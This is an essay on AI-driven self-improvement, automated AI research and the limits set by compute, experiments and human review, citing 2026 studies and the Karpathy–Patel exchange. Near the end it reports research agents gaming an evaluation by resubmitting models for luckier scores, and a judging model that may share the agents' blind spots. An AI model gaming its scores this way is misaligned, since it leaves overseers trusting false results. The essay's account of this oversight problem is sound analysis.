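AI systems can also work on the thinker itself, which Yudkowsky said human culture had never changed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an early case. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten faults such as deception and flattery. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But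 people had chosen the faults and the audit, and did not let Sonnet 5 change the training method. The work also improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its research ability, so it was not a full loop of self-improvement.

Bigger redesigns need a new round of training. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimated how short a round could be. He calculated that all the high-end AI chips in the world at the time could do about 10²⁶ operations a day. He guessed that training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that each level above that would take ten times more than the one before. If human level took 10²⁶ operations, the first step beyond it would occupy every chip for ten days. If it took 10²⁴, the first two steps would take just over a day in total, and the third would take another ten days.

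The chip figures are long out of date, but the general argument still holds, because rounds get longer if each level needs ten times the computing and neither chip supply nor efficiency keeps up. Readers replied that most rounds would not need training from scratch, because developers could adjust existing models and combine their parts. One reader expected better software to bring a 10-fold to 1,000-fold improvement before further progress required new hardware. Sonnet 5 needed only 60 hours, which shows that some useful rounds can be short, but not that short rounds can keep producing large gains.

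The number of workers may matter even more than redesign. Chips could limit the number of AI researchers as food limits population in Kremer's model. If a richer economy builds more chips and those chips run more AI researchers, economic growth would again increase the number of researchers, as it did before birth rates fell, but without the wait for children to grow up. Running one of Chen and colleagues' AI researchers cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

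A million copies are less varied than a million different people, though, and may all think of the same thing. In the discussion under his post, Cannell pointed out that because training is so expensive, the world will have many instances of only a few minds.

### Experiments and chips

Adding researchers speeds up progress less when they all have to wait for results. Chen and colleagues used problems on which each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so their agents could try roughly 150 methods per fault. They warn that some faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make every attempt slow. Running a clinical trial or building a chip factory takes even longer.

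Better judgement can partly make up for this, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models' judgement by having them design experiments on eight unpublished AI research problems. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried out the experiments. Across the eight problems combined, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the best human expert on each. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model could do with 17 hours on a chip what took an expert 40.

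This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores have continued to double only about every 15 months. Both can be true if the last few points of a score take a great deal of computing, so that a slightly better model saves a lot of it. Which trend matters depends on whether a field mainly needs to save computing or to get results nobody has reached before. The test also gave every researcher a fixed problem, so it did not measure whether the models could choose a good one.

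### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems already compete with experienced people on problems with a clear score. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to reduce one fault at a time in small models. For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on one of the faults spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

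The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not try out their ideas and revise them, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The result is good evidence that agents can find methods that work by trying many, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than the researchers.

Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

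The agent's behaviour in the logs may explain this. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and they found many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but it responded by adding caveats. It also left more than half its budget unspent. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

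Stronger models have come out since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

AI systems seem particularly weak at deciding what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers and 50% for guessing. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about four of the other 18, possibly because it gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question.

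People don't judge proposals very reliably either. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement partly by keeping the pairs people felt sure about. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had a fair chance to think.

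*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges AI research proposals by what scientists did next instead of by quick human ratings. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with papers from 2026. The models picked up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Such a test would penalize a model that had a better idea than anyone in the field. However, experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so those ideas do not seem to have been better than the field's.

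AI systems appear to be better at the parts of research where feedback is quick. In human culture, too, people could more easily tell whether a net caught fish than whether a research method was worth teaching.

### Do AI agents have a culture?

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, doubted in October 2025 that AI systems could build on each other's work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested that they get cultural transmission without extra effort, since developers can train each model on the output of others. Karpathy replied that "LLMs don't really have culture right now". He imagined a large scratchpad that models edit for themselves, or one model writing a book for other models to read. He thought the models were not yet capable enough, and compared them to gifted children with perfect memories.

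In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues demonstrated cultural accumulation in simple AI agents by training successive generations on small tasks, such as finding the right order to visit several places. Each generation could watch the previous one but also had to explore for itself. The final generation did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. As with people, accumulation needed a balance between copying and exploring.

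Language models gave less consistent results. In another 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had models play a game in which giving to others makes everyone richer in the long run. The best players survived into the next generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet players became much more cooperative over the generations, but groups of GPT-4o players did not. Whether a culture improved depended on the model, much as it seems to depend on the species in the puzzle-box experiments.

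Some systems pass on improvements to their own tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues survey, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects versions by their scores on programming tests. In one run, the success rate on a standard test rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model and parts of the search process stayed the same, so this loop had a protected level too.

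By 2026 something like Karpathy's scratchpad existed. Chen and colleagues' agents posted every result, with its code, to a shared forum and could extend each other's work. For one fault, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. Removing a shared survey of earlier research cut the result from 29.4% to 20.7%. But each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other. If that difference is due to chance, chance could also explain the forum's apparent effect, which is about the same size.

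The agents also showed how identical copies can limit variety. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% had the model learn from its own unflattering answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. This didn't obviously hurt, since scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. But two days of work on one fault is too short to tell whether such a group would eventually stop improving.

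### A new kind of society?

Evans and colleagues would expect shared forums to matter more than smarter individual models. They attribute past jumps in human intelligence to new forms of social organisation, so they expect the next one to come from huge numbers of people and agents working together. An agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results, which no human team can do.

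They see the same thing inside single models. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason by producing something like a debate between several points of view, and strengthening this debate made them more accurate. This kind of debate also emerged when developers rewarded models only for correct answers.

This evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. The debate emerged because training changed the model, which makes it an upgrade to the individual thinker. Past gains in human intelligence may have been social because people had no way to change the brain. If so, we can infer little from them about a thinker that people can change.

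Larger groups of agents don't necessarily do better, either. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to read a new paper and propose experiments. On average, teams did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. Evans and colleagues could reply that most AI teams have little of the structure that makes human organisations effective, such as specialists and organised disagreement. It is plausible that teams with more of this structure would do better, but this is a prediction about systems that people have yet to build.

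### A technology like print?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) instead compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of people know about supply and demand into one number, and a large model condenses what millions of people have written into something a user can question. Such technologies can transform a society, as print did, but only because people keep supplying new ideas for them to transmit. On this view, large models have no prospect of improving themselves.

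James Evans co-wrote both papers, and they differ partly because AI changed within a year. Farrell and colleagues describe an intelligent agent as something that acts on the world, revises its beliefs in light of evidence and sets itself new goals. They accept that an artificial system could one day do this. Chen and colleagues' agents already ran experiments and changed their methods in response, although people had set the goal. The comparison with print still explains where models got most of their knowledge, but it is little help in predicting what agents can add.

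Karpathy thinks AI continues a much older process of self-improvement. He told Patel that "we've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time", and that search engines, compilers and AI assistants are part of this process. He looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in economic statistics and found only the same steady growth. He expects AI to spread gradually too, leaving growth at about 2% a year.

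Patel answered that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is labour, so it could be like adding billions of people who invent things and start companies. He added that growth had jumped tenfold before, in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy replied that computers had also replaced labour and that he was a little suspicious of the older data. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Karpathy's position partly denies the premise that AI could do everything a person can.

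Steady growth is also weaker evidence for Karpathy's view than it seems. Keeping American growth steady in the twentieth century required a huge increase in research effort. If AI multiplied that effort again within a few years, growth would stay at 2% only if problems became harder just as quickly or something other than research effort limited growth.

### When papers outrun their authors

The time people need to understand new results could hold back progress. Theoretical computer science is already dealing with this. By August 2026, conference-quality papers done almost entirely by AI were becoming more frequent, according to *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026).

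STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027 in response. Its *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. Authors who work that way could not explain their results or suggest what to do next, and conferences are held in large part so that authors can do both.

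No one may submit more than five papers to STOC, and every paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides, but the speaker must be a human author. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Both authors and reviewers may use AI, and authors must disclose any substantial use.

Despite the limit of five, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. If three people read each paper, each of the 99 committee members has about 50 papers instead of 24, before handing any to outside reviewers. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000. ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, and only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field.

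STOC calls its rules experiments, and they may not last. But they show human learning replacing theorem proving as the slow step in the field. This delay comes after a discovery, when other people try to absorb it, whereas Jones's burden of knowledge delayed researchers before they could make one.

Other institutions may take longer to adapt than a conference does. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) notes that companies have to reorganise their work, governments have to acquire expertise and workers have to learn when to trust AI.

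Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the wider economy, as it did with Arabic numerals. But it would not necessarily slow a company whose AI systems use each other's results to build better AI. Progress there is limited by how much checking people require. Axios reported that, as of August, people still chose the research goals and validated the results.

AI companies have good reason to keep validating their agents' results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. But Opus 4.8, which also ran the agents, made the final judgment on each suspected case, and it may share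 their blind spots. A company could shorten each round of development by checking less, but it would risk building each new system on unnoticed mistakes in the last one.
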